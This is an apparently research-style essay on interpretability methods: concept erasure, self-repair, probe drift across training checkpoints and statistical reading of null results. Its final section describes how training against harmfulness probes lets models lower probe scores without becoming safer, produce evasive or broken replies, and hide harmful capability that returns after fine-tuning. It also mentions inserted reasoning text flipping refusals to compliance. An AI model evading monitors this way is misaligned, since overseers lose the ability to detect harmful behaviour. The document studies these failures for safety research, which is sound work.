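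Two checkpoints of one model could differ in the same way as those two models. If training moved the decision from layer 18 to layer 14, the effect of erasing harmfulness at layer 16 could fall from 30 points to 1 even though the model relied on harmfulness just as much as before.

The new site can't be found from probe scores. In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full activation was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, but the intervention in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) had its largest effect at layer 5. The way to find the site is to repeat the erasure at several layers, including some well before the original one.

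The erasure may also have to cover every token position that later layers can read. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent after one of the model's first blocks. Within one attention step, a probe could read the measure almost as well as before the erasure. The eraser equalized only the average over token positions, so individual tokens could still carry the information, and attention could gather it again.

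### Later components compensate for the deletion

Deleting part of a model can also have little effect because other parts compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) deleted single attention layers from language models and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in individual attention heads (the units that carry information between token positions) across ordinary pretraining text, but the compensation was partial and noisy.

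Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task that Makelov and colleagues also used. Three heads help write the right name to the output. Deleting all three lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing those eight heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the preference by a further 0.57, so the deletion alone had shown only about a third of the combined loss.

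The same check works for an erased property. The researcher erases harmfulness, holds selected later components at their normal outputs, and checks whether the erasure now reduces performance more. Freezing every later component would block almost any effect, so the researcher has to choose a few candidates. Freezing also needs its own control, because Gong and colleagues found that freezing eight random heads reduced performance by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

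Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't react to the deletion. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the output, and a later neuron that takes it as input subtracts 1. Deleting the first neuron removes both contributions, so the output falls by 3. A researcher who expected a fall of 4 would report that the model had repaired 1 unit of the damage, when the second neuron had only stopped subtracting.

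To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in one or two important neurons by graded amounts while four language models judged statements true or false. If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. For 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution changed roughly linearly. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. They tested only one task and one token position, so true backups may exist elsewhere.

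If a later component always subtracts part of the signal, the fall of 3 correctly measures how much the output depends on the first neuron. If a backup acts only after the deletion, the fall understates that dependence. Freezing makes the fall larger in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, but erasing at partial strength can.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a component to zero may not remove its signal. If a neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and 5 for its false counterpart, the neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Setting the neuron to 0 strengthens the signal for "true", because 0 is on the same side of neutral as 3 and four times as far away.

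### The encoding is nonlinear

Later layers can still use information when a layer shows pattern D. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a bird-image classifier with a LEACE eraser at layer 9 to remove information about the background. At that layer, the original probe then scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Both linear probes worked again within two layers. The eraser had given land and water backgrounds the same average activation, but the activations still varied in different directions around that average. Later layers can turn this difference back into a linear signal because they can compute products of their inputs.

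A nonlinear probe's score can also overstate how much of a suppressed feature is left. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training suppressed a feature until linear probes were near chance, but a probe built from decision trees still scored about 0.72, down from 0.93. Adding noise a tenth as large as the original activations cut the score to about 0.50. With the same noise, the probe had scored 0.915 before suppression, so the information that survived was much weaker.

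Fel and colleagues order the follow-up checks by how much of the original monitor they change. A researcher first reuses the probe, then refits it, then tries a nonlinear probe at the same layer, then another layer of the same model, and finally a separate model. The separate model can still detect harmful requests, but its success doesn't show that the first model represents harmfulness.

If a nonlinear probe succeeds, the causal test needs a nonlinear eraser. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested one on biographies, using three kinds of nonlinear probe. After erasure, the probes recovered the person's gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. They still identified the person's profession 73% to 75% of the time. Several kinds of probe are necessary because, as Jiang notes, an earlier nonlinear eraser blocked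 one kind without blocking others.

### How to read a null

The diagnosis at C depends on finding that the erasure hurts performance no more than the random control does. This null result could mean that the property doesn't matter, or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the standard remedy. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points, and then tests whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. They do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

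Suppose that at C the real and random erasures cost the same, so the estimated difference is zero, and that they give different outcomes on 6% of prompts:

| Test prompts | Standard error | 90% interval | Verdict with a 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.9 points | −6.4 to +6.4 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 1.2 points | −2.0 to +2.0 | Too small to matter |

The same estimate supports a conclusion in only one of the two cases. About 206 prompts would give an 80% chance of passing if the true difference were zero.

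*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest limit the data support instead of choosing one beforehand. This is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) is right to treat such after-the-fact limits only as statements about which effects the data exclude, because even a very wide interval passes at some limit. It is best to set the 5-point limit beforehand and report the tightest one as well.

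Xun calls steering "null-equivalent" at most Pythia checkpoints because its effect was less than two standard deviations from that of random pushes. This means only that the study didn't detect a difference, which doesn't establish equivalence. The largest steering effect in the study was 0.016, while random pushes typically had effects of 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion-parameter model. A steering effect as large as 0.016 could therefore easily have gone undetected in those two models.

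Small counts mislead in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson placed text defending the request at the start of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, and none of seven refusals turned into compliance. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43%. In a later test, a strong version of the text turned six of ten refusals into compliance.

**A positive control** tests whether the experiment can detect an effect by running the same procedure, at the same site, on something the model is known to need there. Checkpoint A is only a partial control for C. It shows that the software works, but the site may have lost its influence between A and C. A better control erases a different property at C that the output must depend on, such as the language of the prompt if the model always replies in that language. This control should remove about as many dimensions as the harmfulness erasure. Ideally, its effect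 should also be not much larger than the 5-point limit, because detecting a 40-point effect is weak evidence that the experiment could detect a 5-point one.

Reblitz-Richardson used a control of this kind on Llama. Swapping in content from other requests moved the model's moral judgement of the requests consistently, which showed that the swap worked, even though it changed refusals erratically. The model already refused between 83% and 100% of the requests, so its refusal rate could not rise much.

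A test's sensitivity can also vary between sites. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) deleted learned features from Pythia models to see whether each one specifically affected predictions of its associated word. It found evidence of this effect for 24% of the features at layer 4 of the 160-million-parameter model and 58% at layer 16 of the 410-million-parameter model. Without positive controls at both sites, one can't say whether fewer features matter at layer 4 or the test is just less sensitive there.

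The researcher needs **several seeds** because the confidence interval above covers only the choice of prompts. In Jiang's parity experiments with Mamba, the relative loss had a standard deviation of 0.40 across four training runs, nearly as large as its average. One run showed no loss, and anyone who had trained only that run would have concluded that the model didn't need parity. Most public checkpoint series come from a single run, so the researcher can usually vary only the data split, the eraser and the random subspaces. The result then applies to that run, not to the training method in general.

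Comparing checkpoints requires testing the difference between them. A significant drop in performance at B and a non-significant one at C don't by themselves show that use has declined, because the results at C may just be noisier.

A null that passes every check still applies only to the site, kind of intervention and output tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) limits the conclusion from any negative result to "not established". That wording is right unless an equivalence test has passed and the positive control worked. In that case it is a little too strict, because the researcher can rule out an effect of 5 points or more at that site.

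### What to run first when compute is short

Running the unmodified model once on the prompts at each checkpoint gives its behaviour and activations. Computing the frozen and refitted scores from the stored activations takes almost no extra compute. The researcher can also apply the eraser to the stored activations and fit a new probe before running the modified model. If that probe scores 0.93, the property is still decodable after erasure, so the causal test would be void and there is no reason to run it.

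Stored activations can also be used to check whether a deletion removes enough to be informative. Jiang interprets a single-direction deletion only if activations vary along that direction at least three times as much as along a random one, because a deletion that removes almost nothing will look harmless.

The causal tests can start with three checkpoints: the reference, the last one, and the one with the widest gap between the frozen and refitted scores. At each, the most useful first experiment is to erase the new subspace, with several random controls and one positive control. If the erasure does damage and the random controls do not, the next step is a swap, which checks whether the damage comes from losing the harmfulness information or something else in the subspace. The searches for self-repair, other sites and nonlinear encodings can wait, because they mainly help explain a null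 result.

If the erasure causes no extra drop in performance, the order of the tests changes. A whole-activation swap comes first, because it shows whether the site still affects the output. If the site has no effect, the researcher should try earlier layers and other token positions. If it does, the next test is a nonlinear probe on the erased activations, which takes little compute. Freezing later components comes last because it takes the most runs.

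When a result is unclear, it is worth calculating from the saved results whether more prompts would help before adding them. Reblitz-Richardson did this for a ratio whose interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9 and found that no feasible number of prompts would narrow the interval enough, because the model's refusals were already near their maximum. Running a different set of prompts, on which the model refuses about half the time, would have been a better use of the compute than running more of the same prompts.

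## What published checkpoint series show

Each real series discussed here lacks at least two of the six results needed for a diagnosis. Most only compare a refitted probe with the model's answers at each checkpoint. The most detailed series tracks a model's recall of pairings listed in its prompt, first during pretraining and then during reinforcement learning on code.

### In-context bindings during pretraining

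The prompt lists six pairs of a name and a one-word task, adds distracting text, and ends with "The task for [name] is:". Every trial has new random pairings (bindings), so the model can't have memorized them. Guessing among the six listed tasks gives an accuracy of 0.167.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) first used a version of this task in *Legible Failures*, on 16 finished models. When a model got a trial wrong, a probe named the right task 19.6 percentage points more often than chance. As a control, they kept the list fixed and changed only the name in the question. The probe's answer usually changed to match, so the probe was reading the pairing, not just which words appeared in the prompt.

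Ravulapalli and Chadha then refitted such probes across Pythia's public checkpoints. In Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy of a probe at a fixed middle layer rose at each of seven successive checkpoints. Final accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71 in the models with at least a billion parameters, but accuracy stayed close to chance in those with 160 and 410 million.

A second implementation used separate code and one fixed layer chosen on separate trials. Its probe accuracy on Pythia-1.4B rose more, from 0.261 to 0.972. The model's accuracy reached only 0.610, and the final probe identified the right task on 95.3% of the model's errors. The gap between probe and model accuracy widened by about 0.18 with every tenfold increase in training.

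This doesn't establish that the binding became readable before the model began to answer correctly. The second implementation estimated when each curve started to rise, and the two starting points differed by a factor of only 1.15 in training steps, with an interval that includes no difference. The probe was already better than guessing at the first checkpoint, so the series misses the start of its rise. The series does show that the probe's accuracy improved faster than that of the model's answers and finished higher.

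### Better targets or a more responsive model?

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the decoded binding could change the output. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the activation from the model's answer toward the probe's. In Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 1.9% of errors early in training and 66.8% at the end.

They also compared three kinds of push on the same errors: an "oracle" push toward the correct answer, a probe push toward the answer the probe decodes, and a push in a random direction.

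| Model | Step | Errors | Oracle repairs | Probe repairs | Random repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
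| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

The probe repairs for Pythia-1.4B don't quite match the headline figures, which correspond to 6 of 324 errors and 181 of 271. The most likely reason is a slight difference in how the push was constructed.

The strong oracle result at step 8,000 means that later layers could already use the right signal. The weak result at step 1,000 is harder to interpret, because the oracle determines only which answer to push toward, and the direction of the push still comes from the probe's weights. If the probe was poor, the push may have missed the model's own encoding.

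Two things could explain why the probe push improved after step 8,000. The probe may have chosen the right answer more often, or the model may have become more responsive when it did. The oracle result doesn't settle this, because it averages over all errors, including those where the probe chose wrongly. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe chooses correctly, which gives

oracle repair rate − probe repair rate = *P*(wrong target) × (difference in repair rates on those errors)

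Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't save the choice and outcome for each trial, so they can't separate the two factors on the right-hand side, and they leave both explanations open.

The totals still limit how often the probe could have chosen the right target. At step 8,000, the oracle push repaired 183 more errors than the probe push. All of that difference comes from errors where the probe chose wrongly, so the probe was wrong on at least 183 of the 298 errors and right on at most 115 (39%). At the end of training, the probe push repaired 64% of errors, which would be very hard to do with wrong targets, so the targets must have improved.

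It is unclear whether responsiveness also improved. At step 8,000 the probe could have been right on 56 errors with every push working, or on 115 with about half of them working. In a separate set of trials, the probe was right on 23% of errors at step 8,000 and 83% at the end, which suggests that better targets account for most of the improvement. But the probe's layer could differ between the two sets, so this is only a hint. For Pythia-6.9B the same limits overlap, at 16–71% and 55–68%, so the totals don't show even that the targets improved.

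Repair rates also don't count the correct answers that steering spoils. At step 8,000, steering every trial lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238. Steering repaired 56 answers in the 400 trials, so it must have spoiled roughly 60 of the 102 answers that were right without it. At step 143,000, the same procedure raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753.

None of these pushes is an erasure or a swap, so they don't show where the unmodified model gets its answer.

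### Where a wrong answer loses the information

A probe can be right on the model's errors even if the model does not discard the answer on its way to the output. In the two-answer example from the first section, the model always chooses answer 0, so it is wrong exactly when the correct answer, *Z*, is 1. A probe on the final activation is right on all of these errors, but so is a decoder that reads only the two scores, because the second score is *Z* − 2.

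In general, write *R* for the final activation, *S* for the scores computed from it, and *Ẑ* for the top-scoring answer. If *H* is the uncertainty that remains about *Z*, then

*H*(*Z* | *R*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *Ẑ*)

In the example, the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit, so all the loss occurs when the model picks its top answer. Comparing a probe with the model's answer measures the full gap between the first and last values. Testing whether the scores themselves lack information requires comparing a decoder on *R* with a decoder on *S*.

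Ravulapalli and Chadha ran that comparison on Pythia-1.4B. On 193 errors at the final checkpoint, the two decoders' losses differed by 0.007, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162. This is weak evidence that their inputs are equally informative, because the decoders identified the right task on only 14.0% and 18.1% of those errors, about what guessing among the six would give. They were trained on 20 examples per task and tested on a differently worded prompt.

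On the model's errors, the median gap between the top answer's score and the correct answer's score fell from 2.9 at step 1,000 to 1.6 at the end. The top answer alone doesn't show this change, so part of the lag between probe and behaviour may come from counting answers only as right or wrong.

### The same task during code training

The reinforcement-learning series, the OLMo 3 run described in the first section, is the only one here with both a frozen and a refitted probe. The frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted one fell to 0.792. The model's own accuracy with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps.

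Ravulapalli and Chadha give seemingly conflicting results for the refitted probe, reporting a significant decline (*p* = 0.012) in one place and no detected trend in another. The difference may come from the number of checkpoints. They report that the frozen probe fell at every step of the series, with an exact *p* of 0.0004. A perfect ordering of *n* checkpoints has a two-sided *p* of 2/*n*!, which is 0.0004 for seven checkpoints and 0.017 for five. The significant decline therefore seems to come from a series of seven checkpoints, while the passage that reports no trend describes five.

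With five checkpoints, only a perfect ordering is significant at the 5% level. If one pair of neighbouring checkpoints is out of order, *p* rises to 0.083. A decline of 0.07 could therefore easily have failed to reach significance in the shorter series, so the two statements are compatible. The refitted probe probably did lose some accuracy.

The model also answered somewhat worse by the end. It may have kept relying on the encoding but had less information in it to use, or it may have started to rely on the encoding less. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not run an erasure test on either the old or the new subspace. Pushing toward the probe's answer recovered part of the lost accuracy, but that would happen under either explanation.

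### Other series where the probe leads

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tracked eight artificial tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication, in six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Billa counted a task as acquired once the model got at least half of its answers right at three checkpoints in a row, and refitted probes for the correct output token at each checkpoint in the five smaller models. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the probes were well ahead in all eight tasks. These are four of the results for the smallest model:

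| Task | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Sorting five digits | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Parity of six bits | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 0.43 | 0.75 |

The model column measures how often the whole answer is right, while the probe column scores each character separately. For addition, getting each digit right 75% of the time would make a three-digit answer fully correct about 42% of the time, which is roughly the model's score. For parity, the answer is "ODD" or "EVEN", so a probe that gets the first letter right at chance and the rest right every time would score six characters in seven, or 0.86. The gaps for copying and sorting are too large to explain this way, though Billa notes that some probes also score high on a model with random weights.

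The length of the lag is also uncertain. The table shows a lead at one checkpoint, and the checkpoints were 100 steps apart. Billa reports a lag of about 49,000 steps for a logical deduction task in Pythia-2.8B, but that lag doesn't involve a probe. It runs from the recovery of a geometric measure, the effective number of dimensions the activations occupy, to the first signs of correct answers. That measure also collapsed within the first 256 steps on all the standard benchmarks, so the collapse would precede any skill that arrives late. The lag also depends on how behaviour is measured. In the eight tasks, the probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%.

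A cleaner comparison comes from Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They added a large vector to the activations of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Here the probe and the model both choose one of nine numbers, so their scores are comparable:

| Checkpoint | Probe | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | not reported |
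| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was already near its ceiling when the model was still at chance. On the untrained network, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe with shuffled labels, so some of the signal was present before any training. The date probe also did well on untrained Pythia. The size of the gap also depends on the layer where the researchers added the vector. In the released model, accuracy was 89.6% when they added it at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6. Rubin and colleagues did not test whether the model's later success depends on the information the probe decodes.

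*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) shows even more clearly why probes need an untrained baseline. A small transformer learned one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. Probes read the input's remainder after division by 16 perfectly from the trained encoder (the part of the network that reads the input), but also from a random encoder and from the raw digits. Probes did better on the trained encoder only for properties that combine several digits. For the leading digit of the answer, probe accuracy was 0.852 on a random encoder and 0.939 on the trained encoder at step 2,000, although the model didn't solve new problems until about step 44,000.

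So training had made the leading digit more readable about 42,000 steps before the model generalized, but the early encoding may not have been good enough to use. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze the encoder from step 2,000 and trained a new decoder on it for 1,000 steps, the decoder solved 30% of new problems. A new decoder trained on the encoder from step 200,000 solved 93%. This comparison used one seed, but it suggests that the encoding kept improving in ways that the early probe score barely reflected.

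### A series that deletes the old and the new encoding

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) comes closest to a full diagnosis. It follows OpenCoder-1.5B through two trillion tokens of pretraining, and the properties it examines are pieces of Python grammar, such as the keyword "for". For each one, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that respond most strongly to it, deleted them at positions where the grammar determines what comes next, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random neurons. This test was possible for 16 pieces of grammar.

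| Tokens seen | Neurons deleted | Extra loss compared with random deletion (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Current set | 0.06 |
| 84 billion | Current set | 0.25 |
| 2 trillion | Current set | 0.40 |
| 2 trillion | Set from 84 billion tokens | 0.14 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42) |

Performance at these positions had levelled off by 84 billion tokens, but deleting the current neurons did increasing damage after that. A linear probe detected the grammar with a median accuracy of 0.998 to 0.999 at all three checkpoints where it was run. By the end, only 14% of the neurons from 84 billion tokens were still in the current set, so this case fits the "moved, still used" pattern.

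Wilam reports that deleting the old set can't be distinguished from deleting random neurons. The old set may still matter, though, because the interval extends past 0.40, the full effect of deleting the current set. In a direct comparison, the effect of deleting the old set was 0.28 nats smaller than that of deleting the current one, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.77, so the model had shifted much of its reliance to other neurons.

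Wilam's results concern sets of neurons, and a probe's direction can stay fixed while the neurons that contribute to it change. Wilam didn't apply a frozen probe, swap values between prompts, or fit a new probe after the deletion. The last check matters because Jiang's results show that a property often stays readable after a deletion. However, deleting the current set greatly reduced performance, which shows that the model needed those neurons for something at these positions.

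### A rule the model learned and lost

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) reports the checkpoint series most relevant to abandonment. Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text. By step 925, it continued prompts such as "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he" 94% of the time. By step 3,500 it almost never did, though nothing in the training data had changed. It still chose "he" correctly after "Tom cried because". A general preference for "he" had overridden the name's gender cue. The same rise and fall appeared in the smaller public Pythia models, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more.

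In the failed runs, a refitted probe for the name's gender ended at 0.56, close to chance, at the position where the model predicts the pronoun. The probe ended at 0.96 in models trained on children's stories, which kept the rule. If the failed models had only stopped using the name's gender, the probe should have stayed accurate, so the information was apparently no longer reaching that position in a form the probe could read.

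Even this reading needs care, because the probe had scored only 0.50 to 0.64 while the rule was still working. The probe compares an activation with the average for each gender, so it can miss a signal in a direction that varies little. Li and Sreedhar treat its score as a lower bound. In the failed runs, deleting the fitted gender direction changed the preference for "she" by at most 0.22 nats, but this is weak evidence about whether the model uses gender, because that direction barely detects it.

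They also transplanted single components between the best and final checkpoints of the same run. No component from the best checkpoint restored more than 38% of the lost preference in the final model. When they transplanted components from the final model into the best checkpoint, one late component reproduced at least half of the collapse. So the loss seems to involve several parts of the network, any one of which can cause much of it. They ran all these internal analyses after the main results were known, and studied one grammatical rule in very small models.

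### Whether similar checkpoints respond alike to further training

Two checkpoints might contain the same information but respond differently to further training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, examined a related question in one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97. Truong continued training from each of 114 checkpoints in three pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same data, but one had its weight decay tripled for 200 steps. Truong measured the response as the difference in log test loss between the two runs after 500 steps.

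The responses were highly repeatable. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance left after removing the effects of the run and its starting seed, and differences between repetitions accounted for the other 7%. After 2,000 steps, the checkpoints' share had fallen to 53%.

Truong then described each checkpoint by 15 measurements of its weights, activations and gradients. Within a run, these measurements explained 10% to 18% of the variance in the response that weight size and loss left unexplained. Adding them to the matching procedure brought the responses of matched checkpoints 16.1% closer together. But when Truong shuffled the new information in the measurements between runs, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well, so the improvement does not show that the measurements can identify checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike.

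The test could have missed a modest effect, since it reliably detected an artificial signal only when that signal was nearly eight times as strong as the real one. The 15 measurements also describe a network in general rather than probe for a specific property, and the response is measured as overall test loss. The study therefore doesn't show that two checkpoints with equal harmfulness scores would respond differently to safety training, but it gives a reason not to assume they would respond alike. If their response matters, it is safer to continue training from both and compare the results.

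### Order and abandonment

| Series | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Deletion | Other causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravulapalli and Chadha, pretraining | No | Yes | No | Steering |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha, code training | Yes | Yes | No | Steering |
| Billa | No | Yes | No | None of the probed information |
| Rubin and colleagues | No | Yes | No | None of the probed information |
| Gomezjurado Gonzalez | No | Yes | No | New decoder on a frozen encoder |
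| Wilam | No | At three checkpoints | Old and current neurons | None |
| Li and Sreedhar | No | Yes | Current direction | Transplants between checkpoints |

Good evidence shows that a probe can read information from a model well before the model answers correctly. This holds when the probe and the model choose from the same nine options, and when the comparison includes an untrained network. It is also expected, because the researcher trains the probe specifically to read that information, while the model has to learn to use it as one small part of its training.

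There is much less evidence that models later use the information an early probe reads. If a model's answers improve, it has come to use some relevant information, but this may not be what the early probe read. Only Wilam measured how much deleting information harmed the model across training. The harm grew while the intact model's performance stayed flat. This is consistent with the model using the information more, but the result covers only 16 pieces of grammar in one training run.

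The series provide very little evidence about abandonment. None of them includes a property that the model demonstrably relied on at one checkpoint and still encoded, but no longer needed, at a later one. The behaviour disappeared in Li and Sreedhar's model, but the probe was never accurate at the site. Luo and colleagues found that deleted grammar rules stayed readable long after the model stopped producing them, but the model still used those rules to interpret its context.

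The code-training series would be the easiest to extend, because its checkpoints are public and it already has both probes. Erasing the binding at the first and last checkpoints, with random controls and a new probe after each erasure, would show whether the model's reliance on the binding had changed.

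## When the probe's score is itself a training target

In the checkpoint series above, training had a different objective, and the probe was used only to measure the activations. Developers can also include the probe's score in the training objective, for example by penalizing a model whenever a harmfulness probe fires. Training can then directly reward drift away from the probe, so a low harmfulness score may mean only that the model has learned to lower the score.

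### What a penalty on the score does

Suppose the loss includes max(0, 1 + score) for each activation *h*, where a positive score means "harmful". The gradient of this penalty with respect to *h* is the probe's weight vector *w* when the score is above −1, and zero when it is below. Gradient descent therefore pushes every activation that scores above −1 in the same direction, −*w*, whether the text is harmful or not. Shifting all the activations together removes the penalty without changing what the model writes.

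In the drift model from earlier, a shift of 4 noise standard deviations cuts the share of harmful prompts flagged from 93% to 0.6% but leaves the AUC at 0.983.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* supposes that 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who trains without the test and discards every model that fails it ends up with an aligned model half the time, after an average of 5.6 attempts. A developer who trains against the test may do no better than the original 10%, if small changes can make almost every misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned.

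The 50% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but methods that share a flaw may fail together. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, so the line between training and testing is less sharp than the example suggests. It agrees that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment. The 10% figure assumes that evasion is easy, which is less likely if the probe changes along with the model.

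### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared three ways of handling the probe: keeping it frozen, training it further from its current weights after each model update, or retraining it from scratch. At each step, the model wrote replies, the probe scored their layer 19 activations, and training adjusted a LoRA adapter to lower the scores. A second loss term kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

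The models were Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a Llama 3 8B assistant with its refusal behaviour removed. A judge model scored their replies to 40 harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. Utility is the average of three benchmark scores relative to the starting model, calculated here from rounded figures. These are the results for a single linear probe:

| Model | Probe during training | Harmfulness | Utility | AUC of a fresh probe |
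|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | No training | 0.73 | 100% | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Frozen | 0.61 | 102% | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Updated | 0.06 | 96% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Retrained | 0.09 | 96% | 0.88 |
| Llama | No training | 0.76 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Llama | Frozen | 0.53 | 98% | 0.90 |
| Llama | Updated | 0.22 | 96% | 0.90 |
| Llama | Retrained | 0.10 | 95% | 0.90 |

With a frozen probe, the penalty went to zero but the models still complied with many harmful requests. As expected from the gradient, the activations had shifted across the fixed boundary in the way described earlier. Refitting moves the boundary too, so a uniform shift lowers the penalty only briefly, and the model has to change something else.

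The utility figures look good partly because the researchers chose the least harmful checkpoint from each run that kept at least 95% of the original utility. They used a different set of harmful requests to choose checkpoints than the 40 in the table, which makes the harmfulness scores more trustworthy.

The updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90° from their starting direction. The encoding of harmfulness may have turned less, because Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found that probes fitted to different samples from the same model also pointed in very different directions. The three-regime study refitted its probes on the same labelled examples each time, which removes that source of variation, but it doesn't report how far a probe turns when refitted on an unchanged model.

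The models became less harmful while harmfulness stayed just as readable, because a model can stop writing harmful text and still recognize it. The penalty applied to replies the model wrote, while the main readability test used a fixed set of labelled replies. The AUCs also come from the best layer at each checkpoint, and some later layers became harder to read when the probe was retrained from scratch.

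### What the models did instead

With updated probes, at most 1% of replies at the selected checkpoints were explicit refusals, so the lower harmfulness scores don't mean that the models had learned to refuse. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In a similar reply, a fresh probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Many other replies, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The utility benchmarks would not reveal these replies because they use harmless tasks.

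The change was also easy to undo. The researchers fine-tuned four of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. One model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91, while the original Llama assistant, with its ordinary safety training, stayed near 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrides the small LoRA update. Whatever the reason, the models had evidently remained capable of the harmful behaviour, and neither the training probe nor the fresh one detected this.

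The honesty results are more encouraging. Training Qwen3-14B against continuously updated deception probes raised its honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, and its replies stayed coherent. Fresh probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on data like their training data. On the benchmark that measured honesty, they scored only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the original model's probe. Training therefore did little or no harm to monitoring, which was already weak on that benchmark.

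### Using the score to choose between replies

A developer can also use the probe without sending gradients through it. Wehner and Fritz had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each toxic comment, then used preference training (DPO) to favour the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. For comparison, they ranked replies with a text classifier instead.

| Replies ranked by | Toxic replies | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
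|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model's rate was 23%. All the probes stayed accurate after probe-based training, including those that supplied the training signal. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards the model for keeping the distinction the probe detects. That may be right, but they ran each condition only once.

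In the classifier row, probes retrained on the new activations did worse than the old held-out ones, which is puzzling. A shortage of toxic examples could explain it. The labels come from the model's own replies, so if retraining used 500 replies, as the original fits did, an 11% toxicity rate would mean only about 55 toxic ones.

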